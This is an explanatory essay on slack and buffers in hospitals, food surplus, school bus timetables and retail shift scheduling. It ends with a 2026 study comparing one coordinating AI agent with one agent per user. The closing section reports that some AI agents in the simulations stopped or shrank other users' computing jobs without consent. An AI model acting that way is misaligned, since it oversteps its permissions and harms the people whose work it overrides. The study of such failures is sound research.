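Howlett, Cameron and Wood (2026) quantified those delays in three emergency departments in and around Bristol, using 146,000 ambulance responses from July 2023 to May 2025. *Boarding and the crowding tax*, on the medical blog St Emlyn's, reports that in a department with 25 cubicles, five more boarding patients were associated with an extra 7.9 minutes for Category 2 calls, which are serious but not immediately life-threatening, and an extra 51.9 minutes for less urgent Category 3 calls. Delays changed little until boarding patients took up about a quarter of the department's bed capacity, and then rose ever more steeply.

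Response times for Category 1 calls, such as cardiac arrests, hardly increased. The figures fit two interpretations. Howlett and colleagues think the system protected the sickest people, while St Emlyn's calls it rationing that shifts risk to lower-priority patients, since some Category 2 patients get worse while they wait.

Boarding may also use up beds. In the same data, every four hours of boarding was associated with 8.6 more hours on the ward afterwards. Kingman's formula treats service time as fixed, but if crowding lengthens stays, a full hospital will have even fewer free beds. Howlett and colleagues argue, without trial evidence, that a hospital with 20 boarding patients could clear the backlog by admitting one extra patient a day for three weeks and then keeping up with demand. Their data also lacked scores for frailty and for how ill patients were on the day, so frailer or sicker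 patients may have both boarded longer and stayed longer.

The closest thing to a test of the whole chain came in the winter of 2022–23, when the British government spent £700 million to move patients out of English hospitals sooner, largely by paying for places in care homes and care at home. *From Bottlenecks to Bedside* (Yuan and Clarke, 2025) compared the periods just before and after the start of 2023. Ambulances lost half as much time handing over patients, and the average response time for Category 1 calls fell by 2.5 minutes. Among people whose hearts had stopped outside the hospital, the proportion with a pulse on arrival rose by 4.2 percent and the proportion alive after 30 days rose by 3.6 percent, against averages of 26 and 9 percent.

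The timing weakens the result. Money reached local bodies in early December, but Yuan and Clarke set their cutoff in January, partly because response times improved then. Choosing the cutoff this way makes it easier to credit the money with a change that had another cause. Ambulance strikes and winter flu also overlapped with those weeks. The large change in Category 1 responses is also hard to reconcile with the Bristol finding, though ambulance delays before the cutoff were extreme and may have made it impossible to protect even the most urgent callers.

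There is stronger evidence that delay itself causes deaths. In *How important are delays in treatment for health outcomes?*, Lucchese (2024) used rainfall, which slows ambulances, to isolate the effect of response time on patients with heart emergencies. A one-minute increase in average response time led to 105 more deaths a year in one Italian region.

Yet the most prominent British figures on harm from handover delays cover only patients already in the care of an ambulance crew, not these callers. The Association of Ambulance Chief Executives (AACE), which represents the country's ambulance services, had clinicians review a sample of patients who waited more than an hour for handover on 4 January 2021. AACE's *Delayed hospital handovers* (2021) reported that more than eight in ten had probably come to some harm, and just under one in ten potentially to severe harm. *Ambulance handover delays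 in England may harm 1,000 patients a day* (Gregory, 2025) put the number of people potentially harmed in a year at 414,137. AACE named people waiting in the community as being at risk but did not count them. It also found confusion over whether the hospital or the ambulance service should report serious incidents.

AACE also warned that targets for waiting times inside emergency departments could give hospitals a reason to hold patients in ambulances. A hospital that did so would improve its own score while making the next caller wait longer for an ambulance. A trial of bed-management software could also overlook the effect on callers. If the hospital recorded only occupancy and length of stay, it could report a success without learning whether ambulances reached people sooner. It would need response times from the ambulance service to find out.

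A new standard in England requires hospitals to take over every ambulance patient within 45 minutes, according to NIHR YH ARC's *Are ambulance handover delays the new normal in urgent and emergency care?* This makes part of the callers' interest a constraint. Hospitals and ambulance services have tried many ways of speeding up handovers. *How are handover delays from ambulances to emergency departments being addressed* (Santos Gomes, McFadzean and colleagues, 2026), a survey of these methods, found that eight of the 12 ambulance services that replied had staff look after groups of patients, sometimes as many as seven, inside the emergency department. This is pooling again, since one crew can watch several patients while the others leave. The survey did not report the results of these methods, and Santos Gomes and colleagues note that little is known about what works.

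Some hospitals have sharply cut ambulance handover delays. AACE (2026) describes George Eliot Hospital, where staff at all levels accept that holding ambulances endangers people waiting for one, and where a senior manager steps in when a delay approaches 45 minutes with no plan to end it. In March 2023, its share of handovers longer than an hour was a quarter of the national average. In South West England, hospitals and the ambulance service began making decisions together, and several hospital trusts cut average handover times by two-thirds or more in a year, according to AACE's *National efforts to reduce handover delays*. AACE picked these cases because they went well, so they don't show what a typical hospital should expect.

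Faster handover can also shift danger back to patients inside the hospital if staff put them in corridors to make room. AACE calls corridor care unacceptable as a long-term solution. But it argues that while demand exceeds capacity, spreading the risk across the system is safer than leaving people waiting for help when no clinician has seen them.

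## Surplus that reaches others: unsold food and food banks

A bakery's unsold bread can help outsiders every evening, unlike an empty hospital bed. How much is left over depends partly on how uncertain the baker is about tomorrow's customers.

### How many tubs to order

Suppose a shop sells tubs of cut fruit that it must clear from the shelf at closing time. Each tub costs the shop £1 and sells for £3. If the shop orders one tub too many, it loses £1. If it orders one too few, it loses £2 of profit, and the manager estimates that the empty shelf costs another £2 because some customers do the rest of their shopping elsewhere. Economists call deciding how many to order the *newsvendor problem*, after a newspaper seller who must buy the day's papers before knowing how many people will want one.

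Write F(Q) for the probability that customers want no more than Q tubs. Adding one more tub to an order of Q loses £1 if demand is Q or less and saves £4 if demand is higher. The shop should keep adding tubs until the two balance:

£1 × F(Q) = £4 × (1 − F(Q)), so F(Q) = 4/5.

In general, the target probability is cᵤ / (cᵤ + cₒ), where cᵤ is the cost of ordering one item too few and cₒ is the cost of ordering one too many. This shop should order enough to satisfy every customer on 80 percent of days.

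The demand forecast turns that target into an order. Suppose demand follows a normal curve with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation, σ, of 20. Eighty percent of the curve lies below the point z = 0.84 standard deviations above the mean, so the shop orders 100 + 0.84 × 20, or about 117 tubs. Average leftovers are

σ × [z × F(Q) + φ(z)],

where φ(z) is the height of the standard normal curve at z, here 0.28. This comes to about 19 tubs a day. Now suppose new software halves the forecast error.

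| | σ = 20 | σ = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Tubs ordered | 117 | 108 |
| Average leftovers | 19.1 | 9.5 |
| Average unmet demand | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| Average daily cost of leftovers and shortages | £28 | £14 |

With the better forecast, the shop keeps a smaller buffer without running out more often, as with the depot's spare vans. A charity that collects the leftovers gets half as much, though nobody decided to give less.

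The charity's clients can affect this order only through cₒ, the cost to the shop of an unsold tub. If tax relief on donated food is worth 20p a tub, that cost falls to 80p and the target rises to 83 percent. At the old forecast error, average leftovers then rise to about 21 tubs a day. This is an increase of two tubs, whereas the better forecast removes nearly ten.

### Software that writes the order

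*Using Artificial Intelligence to Reduce Food Waste in Grocery Retail* (Pacific Coast Collaborative, 2022) describes pilots of this kind of ordering software by two large American grocery chains, in more than 1,300 stores between 2020 and 2022. One chain used Afresh's system and the other used Shelf Engine's, both mainly for fruit and vegetables. Such systems predict demand from daily sales, and some also use stock levels, weather and season. In the pilots, food waste fell by an average of 14.8 percent per store.

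In the newsvendor model, leftovers are proportional to the forecast error, σ, so a drop in σ from 20 to 17 would produce a fall of that size. Real shops also over-order for other reasons. Many pile produce high because customers like full displays, and software that trims those displays reduces leftovers without improving the forecast.

The collaborative, an alliance of West Coast governments, wrote the case study with the two vendors. One pilot lasted only eight weeks, and the case study describes no comparison group of stores that kept their old methods. It gives results for waste, profit, labour and emissions, but not donations. The 14.8 percent is reasonable evidence that the software reduces waste, but it does not show how much of the avoided waste would have gone to landfills and how much to food banks.

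### Half-empty fridges in Virginia

WHRO's *Grove Christian Outreach Center grapples with AI-driven loss in fresh food donations* (2026) reports what may be the same change, as seen by a charity that receives donated food. The center, near Williamsburg, Virginia, opened a free grocery store in late 2024 and at first filled its fridges easily. By mid-2025, executive director Katie Patrick was finding them half empty. Donations of fresh food had fallen by roughly half, although the center was doing nothing differently. When its leaders looked into why, they learned that stores were now using AI to manage stock and ordering. The center serves up to 300 families a week and has had to give each of them less fresh food.

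The explanation is plausible, but one pantry's account can't show whether it is right. WHRO names no store or ordering system and gives no figures from store records. The free grocery had been open for less than a year when donations fell, so an unusually good start could account for some of the drop. A drop this large is also hard to explain by software alone if a typical store wastes only about 15 percent less. A pantry that depends on a few stores could still lose half its supply if those stores changed more than most, or if the regional food bank moved some of its pickups to another charity.

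RetailWire's *Food Banks Turn to Farmers as Grocer Donations Fade* (2009), a brief trade notice from long before modern AI, attributed a drop in supermarket donations to more efficient inventory management. It gave no figures, but it suggests that AI has continued an older trend.

### Surplus and donations on the Pacific Coast

Better data come from the Pacific Coast Food Waste Commitment, a partnership of governments and grocers. Each year it collects figures from chains with about half of the grocery market in California, Oregon and Washington, then scales them up to the whole region. From 2019 to 2022, unsold food fell by 25 percent, or nearly 190,000 tons. Pacific Coast Food Waste Commitment (2024) also reported that the amount of unsold food that stores donated rose by 20 percent. If that were right, food banks would have received more food while surplus shrank.

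The 20 percent rise was in the *share* of unsold food that stores donated, which reached 15.5 percent in 2022. Because the total amount of unsold food fell by 25 percent, stores donated less food overall (1.20 × 0.75 = 0.90). The full analysis, Pacific Coast Food Waste Commitment's *Big Progress in Reducing Retail Food Waste* (2024), shows a 10 percent fall in meals donated.

Food banks therefore lost food, but far less than one might expect from the drop in surplus. Based on the percentages, donations fell by about 10,000 tons while surplus fell by 190,000, which was possible because most surplus had never reached anyone. In 2022, nearly half went to landfill, compost or anaerobic digestion, in which microbes break food down into gas. A fruit shop that used to donate three of its 19 leftover tubs can still donate three when it has only nine or ten left over, if its staff take more care over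 what they throw away.

The Pacific Coast Food Waste Commitment's *2024 Year-End Data Report* (2025) shows that donations fell by another 9.2 percent in 2023 and that the share of unsold food that was donated returned to about its 2019 level. By then, unsold food was 23 percent below its 2019 level, and meals donated were 21 percent below theirs. Over the four years, donations had fallen almost in proportion to surplus, as they would in the newsvendor example if the shop always donated the same share.

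Donations fell in 2023 even though unsold food rose by 2.4 percent, so a shortage of surplus can't explain the drop. The commitment suggests that donations fell because donating and recycling food may have become more expensive or harder to arrange, and because more of the surplus was prepared food, which is difficult to donate safely.

The mix of unsold food also changed. Between 2019 and 2022, the tonnage of unsold meat and seafood fell by 47 percent and that of produce by 26 percent, while that of bread and bakery goods rose by 13 percent. If donations followed the same pattern, a pantry could have received nearly the same weight of food as before, but with more bread and fewer vegetables. That would fit the account from Virginia, which is specifically about fresh food.

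These figures do not isolate the effect of AI. Albertsons, one of the reporting chains, said it used Afresh's software to order produce, but the pandemic, supply chain disruptions and high inflation happened in the same years. Stores also lost track of about 30 percent of their unsold food in 2022, almost twice as much as they recorded as donated. That untracked share had shrunk since 2019, so the 2022 records probably include some donations of the kind that stores missed in 2019. If so, donations actually fell by more than 10 percent.

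### National totals

Feeding America, a network of more than 250 food banks, publishes the sources of its meals in its impact reports. The table compares those sources in the first three months of 2025 (*Summer 2025 Impact Report*, 2025) and 2026 (*Summer 2026 Impact Report*, 2026).

| Source | Jan–Mar 2025, million meals | Jan–Mar 2026, million meals | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donations from retailers | 504 | 520 | +3% |
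| Donations of fresh produce | 181 | 190 | +5% |
| Donations from manufacturers | 170 | 160 | −6% |
| Federal commodities | 266 | 182 | −32% |
| Food the network bought | 256 | 305 | +19% |

Retail donations to Feeding America's network rose from about 2 billion pounds in the year to June 2021 to 2.2 billion in the year to June 2024, according to MealConnect, the organization's online platform for matching donors with food banks. Feeding America's *Annual Report 2025* (2025) records a further nationwide increase in food from retailers the following year. If AI ordering had halved donations across the country, these totals would have dropped sharply.

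The retail totals could still hide a smaller loss at each store, because the network was also putting more effort into collecting food. Since 2022, Feeding America has given more than $50 million to 64 food banks to help local pantries pick up food from stores. Donated pounds rose by 18.5 percent among food banks with these grants and by 13 percent among the others. Food banks that won grants may have been better organized to begin with, so the money may not account for the whole difference. The retail total also counts fresh and tinned food together, so it could grow while fresh donations shrank.

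Using grocers' records, the U.S. Food Waste Pact (2025), a voluntary agreement among food businesses, estimates that meals donated by retailers nationwide rose by 30.7 percent in 2024. But the share of unsold food with an unknown destination fell from 27 to 15 percent in the same year, and the pact attributes much of the change to better reporting. Its estimates are also unstable. It first put unsold food in 2023 at 7 million tons and later at 3.9 million.

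The grocers' records probably miss many donations. The pact's figures imply that retailers nationwide gave away about 1.5 billion pounds in 2024, less than the 2.2 billion that Feeding America's network alone counted in the year to June 2024. The two sources may define retail differently, but some of the food with an unknown destination presumably ended up in pantries.

### Other reasons for empty shelves

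A pantry can also run short because more people come. Marketplace's *Food banks are getting more requests and fewer donations* (2026) reports that over 5.5 million Americans have lost SNAP, the federal benefit that helps poor households buy food, since Congress cut it in July 2025. Inflation and fuel prices have added to demand. Feeding South Florida served about 1.2 million people in 2024 and 1.7 million in 2025. With the same amount of food, it would have had 29 percent less for each person.

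The head of Philabundance, a food bank in Philadelphia, was describing a drop in gifts of money from ordinary people, who are also short of cash, so the "fewer donations" in Marketplace's headline have little to do with supermarkets. The fall in federal commodities has hit some places hard. *Facing declining federal support, Kentucky food banks once again turn to community* (Goodman, 2026) links that fall and reduced food assistance to Kentucky pantries' struggle to meet demand.

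These changes would leave a fridge emptier even if every store donated as much as before. But the Virginia pantry reported that stores were donating less, which these changes don't explain. Higher food prices might explain it, because more shoppers then buy marked-down food that would otherwise have been left for charity.

Separating these causes would require each store's daily records of how much of each product it ordered, sold, marked down, donated and threw away, plus the date it began using the new software. Large chains usually install such systems in some stores before others, so researchers could compare stores that had switched with similar stores that had not. If leftovers fell after the switch and the donated share stayed the same, the ordering system would be the likely cause of any drop in donations. If leftovers held steady while donations fell, the cause would be collection,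 markdowns or the store sending its surplus elsewhere. Pantry records would show whether the regional food bank had redirected any pickups. The chains in the pilots presumably hold much of this information, but the published case study contains none of it.

### The case for less surplus

Surplus is a wasteful way to feed people. On the Pacific Coast in 2022, stores left about six and a half tons of food unsold for every ton they recorded as donated. At least 94 percent of the greenhouse gas emissions from the region's unsold groceries occurred before the food left the store, on farms, in lorries and in cold storage. Stores can avoid those emissions by ordering less. Donating unsold food instead of sending it to a landfill can't undo them, though it may prevent some emissions elsewhere if the donated food replaces other purchases.

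The Pacific Coast Food Waste Commitment also argues that unsold food raises prices for shoppers. This seems right in principle, since a shop has to recover the cost of what it throws away. Lower prices would also help people who use pantries, because they buy groceries too. But the Commitment does not estimate the effect, and a shop that wastes less might keep the savings as profit.

Unsold food is also a poor match for what people need. Feeding America reports that protein is among the foods its clients request most, and that donations fall well short of demand. A family that depends on a shop's surplus gets whatever the shop expected to sell that day but didn't, which is more likely to be pastries than chicken.

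This makes a strong case for better ordering, but the benefits and losses fall on different people. In the fruit example, the better forecast saves the shop £14 a day, about £9.50 from fewer unsold tubs and £4.50 from fewer shortages. Even if the charity had been collecting every leftover tub, the shop could spend the £9.50 on replacing those the charity lost and still be £4.50 better off, before paying for the software. If the charity had been getting only 15 percent of them, replacing its loss would cost about £1.40. The shop could therefore make up for the lost surplus cheaply by giving deliberately, but its objective doesn't include doing so.

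The Global FoodBanking Network's *How is Artificial Intelligence Transforming the Food System* argues that optimization can never remove surplus completely, so companies will keep needing food banks. The network's members distributed 17 percent more in 2024 than in 2023. The newsvendor model supports the claim that some surplus will remain, because leftovers reach zero only if the forecast is perfect. But the article is a pitch to potential donors, and the remaining surplus may not be enough for food banks.

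### How food banks have responded

Many food banks are trying to collect a larger share of what stores still have. Costanzo (2026) describes in *Making Retail Rescue Stronger than Before* how Feeding San Diego moved this work from its program staff to its supply-chain team. Since the 2022 financial year, the food its partner charities collect from stores has grown from just under 15 million pounds a year to more than 21 million. At one local retailer, staff visited the head of every department, and yearly donations rose from about 13,000 pounds to more than 187,000. That retailer must have been throwing away, or sending elsewhere, a lot of edible food.

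The food bank's chief operations officer, Patty O'Connor, estimates that one more employee could add 20 pickups a week, or about 400,000 pounds of food a year. Her estimate assumes 400 pounds per stop, the top of the usual range of 300 to 400. If better ordering by stores halved that amount, the same employee and truck would bring back half as much, and some stores might no longer be worth the trip. Shortages of trucks and labour already limit collection. According to the Brooklyn Eagle, food banks often can't reach every store daily and have little idea in advance how much food will be waiting. A store with a good demand forecast could help by telling them what to expect.

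Food banks are also replacing donated surplus with food they choose. The Virginia center is raising money for fresh produce, approaching particular grocers and farmers, and planning to use vegetables from a community garden. Across Feeding America's network, purchases rose by 49 million meals from the first quarter of 2025 to the first quarter of 2026. That made up for more than half of the 84 million meals lost from federal commodities, but the network had to pay for food that the government used to provide.

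## Time buffers in school and work timetables

Spare time in a timetable is harder to count than unsold bread on a shelf. It may look like a bus parked outside a school, and a planner who wants fewer buses will see one that could be used elsewhere.

### How a gap stops a delay from spreading

Suppose a school district has 600 buses, and each makes two runs every morning. The timetable allows the first run its average length, then leaves a gap before the second, so the second run starts late only when the first overruns by more than the gap. Assume the length of the first run follows a normal curve with a standard deviation of 10 minutes. With a 20-minute gap, about 14 buses (2.3 percent) start their second run late. Cutting the gap to 5 minutes raises that to about 185 buses (30.9 percent).

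As with waiting times in a queue, the harm grows faster as the buffer shrinks. Cutting the gap from 20 minutes to 15 makes another 26 buses late, while cutting it from 10 to 5 makes another 90 late.

If every bus also makes a third run, with the same gap before it and the same variation in the second run, 20-minute gaps leave about 14 third runs starting late. That is no more than for the second run, because the gap nearly always absorbs any earlier delay. With 5-minute gaps, the number of late starts rises from 185 for the second run to about 230 for the third.

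The shorter gap before the second run frees 15 minutes per bus, or 150 hours of bus time each morning. The average delay it passes on is

σ × [φ(z) − z × (1 − Φ(z))],

where σ is 10 minutes, z is the gap in standard deviations, and φ(z) and Φ(z) are the height of the normal curve at z and the share of it below z. This comes to about 5 seconds per bus with the 20-minute gap and 2 minutes with the 5-minute gap. If 40 children ride each second run, their combined delay grows from about 34 hours a morning to 790. The district's budget would show the 150 hours it saved, but not the extra hours the children lost.

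These figures are averages over many mornings. Delays often happen together, so far more than 185 buses could run late on a day with snow or unfamiliar routes.

### Louisville, August 2023

Jefferson County Public Schools, which covers Louisville, Kentucky, had enough bus drivers for only 550 routes in 2023, down from about 950 ten years earlier, according to superintendent Marty Pollio in *A District's Bus 'Disaster' Highlights a Nationwide Driver Shortage* (Blad, 2023). The district ran 770 routes in 2021–22 and wanted to get down to 600. It hired AlphaRoute, a Massachusetts company, to redesign its routes and school start times, and in July 2023 AlphaRoute delivered a plan that used 567 buses.

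The fullest account of what followed is Prismatic Services' *An Assessment of the Transportation Program and the Transportation Activities*, an audit the district commissioned. It reproduces the form on which the district stated its wishes. The district's primary objective was greater efficiency "in order to improve student experience", with later starts for teenagers, less crowded buses and shorter rides as examples. AlphaRoute responded with a note to reduce the number of buses and change certain schools' start times. The objective no longer included crowding or ride length, though the constraints still limited both.

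AlphaRoute's notes also changed several of the time allowances that the district had suggested.

| Allowance | District's answer | AlphaRoute's later figure |
|---|---|---|
| Arrival before the morning bell | 15–20 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Wait at a school before the next run | 5–10 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Time at each stop | 60 seconds | 30 seconds |
| Time for each pupil to get on or off | 10 seconds | 5 seconds |
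| Longest ride | 60 minutes, already extended | 70 minutes, or 90 for magnet pupils |

Magnet schools are specialized schools that draw pupils from across the district. A district employee had put question marks after three of these answers, apparently without knowing the real figures. AlphaRoute said in WHAS11's *Auditing company blames JCPS and AlphaRoute for August bus fiasco* that the district had directed the changes.

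Drivers had been used to making two runs each morning and afternoon, or three if they also served an early childhood school. By January 2024, 382 of 554 buses made at least three runs in the morning, and 548 of 564 made at least three in the afternoon.

The buffer before the bell had also given pupils who relied on school breakfast time to eat. Prismatic Services pointed out that a child who arrives five minutes before lessons can't collect and eat a meal in the cafeteria. The district's food services department had no meaningful part in the planning.

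Many people warned that the plan would fail. The district opened an online comment form on 24 July and received thousands of complaints about long walks and dangerous stops, according to the Associated Press's *Kentucky's largest school system cancels 2 days of classes* (2023). One mother said her two young children had to walk almost half a mile along roads without sidewalks to catch a 6 a.m. bus for a 7:40 start. The transportation department told her nothing could change. Several days before term, district leaders had a list of more than 70 schools where they expected buses to be 20 to 30 minutes late. When one school pointed out that its buses would arrive more than an hour after dismissal, the central office replied, in effect, that they would see what happened on the first day.

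On 9 August, the last child got home just before 10 p.m. Louisville Public Media's *JCPS 'transportation disaster' brings panic as families go hours* (2023) describes a five-year-old who got home around 9 p.m. on her first day of kindergarten, after her parents had called the police. Police received 59 calls about missing children that afternoon and evening, though most callers soon found the child. The district then cancelled six days of classes.

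### Tight routing or poor preparation

The audit blamed both AlphaRoute and the district. The district introduced a new school choice plan, new start times and new routes on the same day. Louisville Public Media's *Audit reveals JCPS botched transportation rollout the result of sprawling central office* (2024) reports that the district kept its own transportation department out of most of the planning, and that its staff ignored warnings and never checked AlphaRoute's references. The final routes arrived in mid-July, when staff would normally have been making last-minute adjustments. According to the audit, the routes left out most pupils at two schools and about 1,500 others whom the choice plan had allowed to stay at their old schools.

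AlphaRoute disputes much of this. In WHAS11's *AlphaRoute, the consulting company JCPS used, says it did not use AI*, the company blamed the district for adding about 5,000 stops without allowing time for them. It also denied ever using AI in its work for the district, although Blad's article describes it as a company that uses AI. Its chief executive, John Hanlon, told Louisville Public Media that AlphaRoute delivered a complete plan in May. He said the district then asked for another plan based on new data, which it did not supply until mid-June. He also said that fewer than 100 pupils lacked a stop, and he called Prismatic a competitor.

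Prismatic denied being a competitor and said that the May files were incomplete, according to Louisville Public Media's *JCPS busing contractor disputes audit findings in report sent to school board* (2024). Prismatic's estimates of the stops needed to repair flaws in AlphaRoute's plan add up to 5,018, almost exactly the number the district added. But the total is a reconstruction, because neither AlphaRoute nor the district could give the auditors a breakdown of staff's reasons for adding the stops. District managers accepted nearly all the audit's recommendations but objected to how the lead auditor presented them (Louisville Public Media, 2024).

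Bus location data help separate the two causes. On 9 August, 45 percent of recorded arrivals at schools with a 7:40 start came after the bell. The share rose to 74 percent at schools starting at 8:40 and 82 percent at those starting at 9:40. Most buses on the earliest runs had not served another school first, so their lateness probably came from missing stops, unrealistic running times and drivers who did not know the roads. Delays carried over from earlier runs would explain much of the increase at schools with later starts, though some buses had no arrival data and traffic may have differed by time of day.

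By December, drivers had had four months to learn the routes. In Prismatic's survey of principals, 56 percent of those at the earliest schools said their last morning bus arrived by the first bell, compared with 3 percent at schools starting between 8:40 and 9:30 and none at schools starting later. This pattern suggests that the timetable was a cause of the delays. However, when the auditors visited 12 schools in January, they found late buses at every start time, and the district had already struggled with lateness the year before because it had too few drivers.

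The children were lost mostly because of poor preparation. One eight-year-old boarded the wrong bus wearing a tag that her mother thought dated from the previous year, and longer gaps in the timetable would not have prevented that. But poor preparation and short gaps also made each other worse. A stop that staff added at the last minute delayed one run, and the five-minute gap before the next school's run was too short to absorb the delay.

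The district may also have cut the wrong slack, removing time between bus runs while keeping empty seats. It planned for every eligible pupil, about 62,700, but drivers counted only about 51,100 riders in December. Anne Arundel County in Maryland, with 64,085 eligible pupils, used 519 buses and three start times. It counted its riders and assigned more pupils to some buses than they had seats, knowing that many would not turn up. Empty seats do little for anyone, so using them could have preserved some of the minutes between runs. Prismatic had worked on Anne Arundel's routes, which gives it an interest in the comparison. Louisville's new head of operations insisted that "we have trimmed about as much as we possibly can".

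For the following year, the district planned to design its own routes, start with 44 pupils per bus and give drivers more time to practice, according to WDRB. It also decided to cut busing to magnet schools, and its proposal to the board would have ended transportation for 14,000 pupils. The cut would ease the timetable for the remaining riders, but other families would have to arrange their own transportation. Prismatic had warned that such a cut would be inequitable.

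### Start times in Boston

Dynamic Ideas, which trades as AlphaRoute, developed its school software after a project in Boston in which researchers from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology redesigned bus routes. Their algorithm cut the fleet by 7 percent in the summer of 2017, according to *Bus Routing Optimization Helps Boston Public Schools Design Better Policies*. The researchers then turned to start times. Boston staggers these so that one bus can serve several schools, and changing one school's time may therefore force changes at others. *Optimizing schools' start time and bus routes* (Bertsimas, 2019) describes using local search, which improves a solution through a series of small changes, to compare competing priorities.

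The school committee approved the new times unanimously in December 2017. The share of secondary pupils starting after 8 a.m. would rise from 27 to 94 percent, and the share of elementary pupils leaving after 4 p.m. would fall from 33 to 15 percent. Medical research on teenagers' sleep supports the later secondary starts. But 84 percent of the city's 125 schools would change their hours, and 17 would open at least two hours earlier.

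WBUR's *After BPS Reschedules School Start Times By Computer, Parents Push Back* (2017) describes parents' reactions to the plan. Patrick Banfield's five-year-old son would finish school at 1:55 instead of 4:10. Banfield and his wife both worked, and he expected to pay thousands of dollars more for after-school care. Lucy Karp, aged three, used a feeding tube and needed almost two hours to get ready. Her school would open at 7:15 instead of 8:30, although the district had promised exceptions for schools with many medically fragile pupils. Some other parents welcomed the plan, including a mother of three at Lucy's school who looked forward to having her children home earlier.

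Schools had created the late dismissals by accident when they lengthened their day. Officials saw them as a problem because small children were walking home in the dark. Yet for a parent who worked until five, a school that closed at 4:10 provided hours of free child care, and the plan did not replace that care.

A district analysis found no link between the time changes and race or income. The Boston branch of the NAACP, a civil rights organization, objected that parents of colour more often had low-wage jobs with little flexibility and would struggle to pay for extra childcare. Both claims can be true, because an analysis of clock times alone would not show that a lawyer can pay for childcare after the same two-hour change that can make a cashier lose her job.

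*5 questions about Boston's plan to change school start times, answered* (2017) reported nearly 9,000 signatures on a petition, and five city councillors asked the district to reconsider. The district never introduced the new times, according to K-12 Dive. Boston's parents had the advantage of seeing their schedule nine months before it was due to start, while Louisville's comment form opened 16 days before term. But the reversal also left many teenagers with the early starts that the plan would have ended.

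### Shifts that follow the forecast

Shops use scheduling software to forecast how many customers will come in each part of the day and to assign staff to match. When the forecast is uncertain, a shop can pay for spare staff or use *on-call shifts*, which require employees to keep time free without pay. A worker who keeps six hours free and learns that morning that she isn't needed has given the shop an unpaid six-hour buffer.

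Williams, Lambert and colleagues (2018), in *Stable Scheduling Increases Productivity and Sales*, cite a 2016 survey of American hourly workers. Four in five said their weekly hours varied, by an average of 38 percent of their usual hours. Two in five had a week's notice or less of their schedule, including 28 percent who had three days or less.

The researchers tested an alternative at 28 stores of the clothing retailer Gap, in and around San Francisco and Chicago, from November 2015 to August 2016. They randomly assigned 19 stores to a package of changes and left nine as controls. Managers at the 19 stores tried to keep shift times consistent and give each employee the same shifts every week. A core group of part-timers received a soft guarantee of at least 20 hours a week, and staff could swap shifts through an app. Some stores also got extra staff at times when data suggested sales would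 rise.

*Doing Well by Doing Good* (Kesavan, Lambert and colleagues, 2022) reports that sales rose by 3.3 percent and labour fell by 1.8 percent, which together raised productivity by 5.1 percent. The 2018 report gave a 7 percent rise in median sales, but the later, peer-reviewed estimate is the better guide. The treated stores received the whole package, so the trial can't show which part worked. The trial also covered only one retailer, and a lot of instability remained in the treated stores.

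Still, random assignment makes this strong evidence that Gap's usual schedules were costing it money. Changes in customer traffic explained only 30 percent of the week-to-week variation in payroll hours. Managers attributed much of the rest to head office, which sent inaccurate shipment information, changed promotions at the last minute and arranged visits by executives. Employees' free time was therefore a buffer for the company's planning errors as well as for swings in demand.

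Seattle, Oregon and several other places have passed *fair-workweek laws*, which typically require advance notice of shifts and extra pay for late changes. The Gap trial does not measure the effect of such notice, because all 28 stores, including the controls, had already begun giving two weeks' notice and stopped using on-call shifts. It does suggest that notice is practical, since stores published nearly 90 percent of schedules on time in the first three quarters of 2016, though Gap later shortened the notice period to ten days. Extra pay puts a price on late changes that scheduling software can take into account. If a change costs an additional hour's wages, making one to save half an hour's wages would lose money, but the software may still cancel a six-hour shift.

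Workers can quit, as many in retail do, but their children have no contract with the shop and no place in its objective. A parent who learns on Thursday that she works on Sunday has to find someone to look after them, and a cancelled shift means less money for food. The Aspen Institute describes a survey, by researchers who also worked on the Gap experiment, in which 51 percent of retail workers reported at least moderate food insecurity in the previous month. Low pay would cause much of that even with steady shifts, so the figure doesn't show how much harm unstable scheduling does. Equitable Growth's *Retail workers' unpredictable schedules affect sleep quality* reports that poor schedules led to poor sleep among Gap's workers. These findings make harm to children plausible but do not measure it.

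Schools and shops may rely on the same parent's time without knowing it. A district that moves dismissal to 1:55 assumes that someone can be home by then, while a shop that posts shifts three days ahead assumes that the same person is free to work.

### One agent for everyone, or one each

With AI agents, every customer can now have their own scheduler. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared this arrangement with a single agent acting for everyone. It tested up to five models in 77 simulated scenarios, in which users shared a computing budget, a queue for software changes, a group order or booking, or a clinic's calendar.

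The clinic was fully booked when urgent patients began to call. To fit one in, an agent had to move a routine appointment, then notify and rebook the displaced patient. A case counted as a success only if the urgent patient had an appointment before the deadline and the displaced patient had a new one. In one arrangement, a single coordinator handled every caller. In another, each caller had a separate agent, 17 to 52 in all, and the agents could message each other and read shared notes. Half of the 24 clinic scenarios gave all the facts about a patient's urgency in one call, and the rest spread them over two to five calls.

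| Model | One call: coordinator | One call: agent each | Scattered: coordinator | Scattered: agent each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 83.3% | 71.1% | 84.6% | 70.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 88.7% | 85.2% | 59.6% | 44.8% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 96.8% | 92.8% | 92.6% | 56.9% |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 89.9% | 89.6% | 70.2% | 44.9% |
| Qwen3.8-max | 92.1% | 82.5% | 76.3% | 67.9% |

The coordinator did better in every comparison, though the difference was negligible with GPT-5.6-terra and complete information. Missing information explains only part of the gap. When facts were scattered and Opus 5's agents failed to book a patient in time, some agent had all the facts by the end in 80 percent of cases. Messaging did not reliably help. Opus 5's agents succeeded in 81.0 percent of cases without messaging and 69.5 percent with it.

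The gap was larger with the shared computing budget, where Opus 5's agents achieved 30 percent of the best possible value and its coordinator achieved 64 percent. As teams grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of GPT-5.6-sol's agents that ever acted fell from 82 to 25 percent. The GPT and Qwen agents also often stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent.

Better instructions closed the gap at the clinic. Paliskara and colleagues told every agent to insist on a same-day visit for urgent patients, use relevant information from other callers and complete the booking before ending the call. Success rose to 95.3 percent for Opus 5 and 91.8 percent for Sonnet 5, higher than either model's coordinator achieved without those instructions. Separate agents can therefore share a calendar well, at least when someone has written rules for it.

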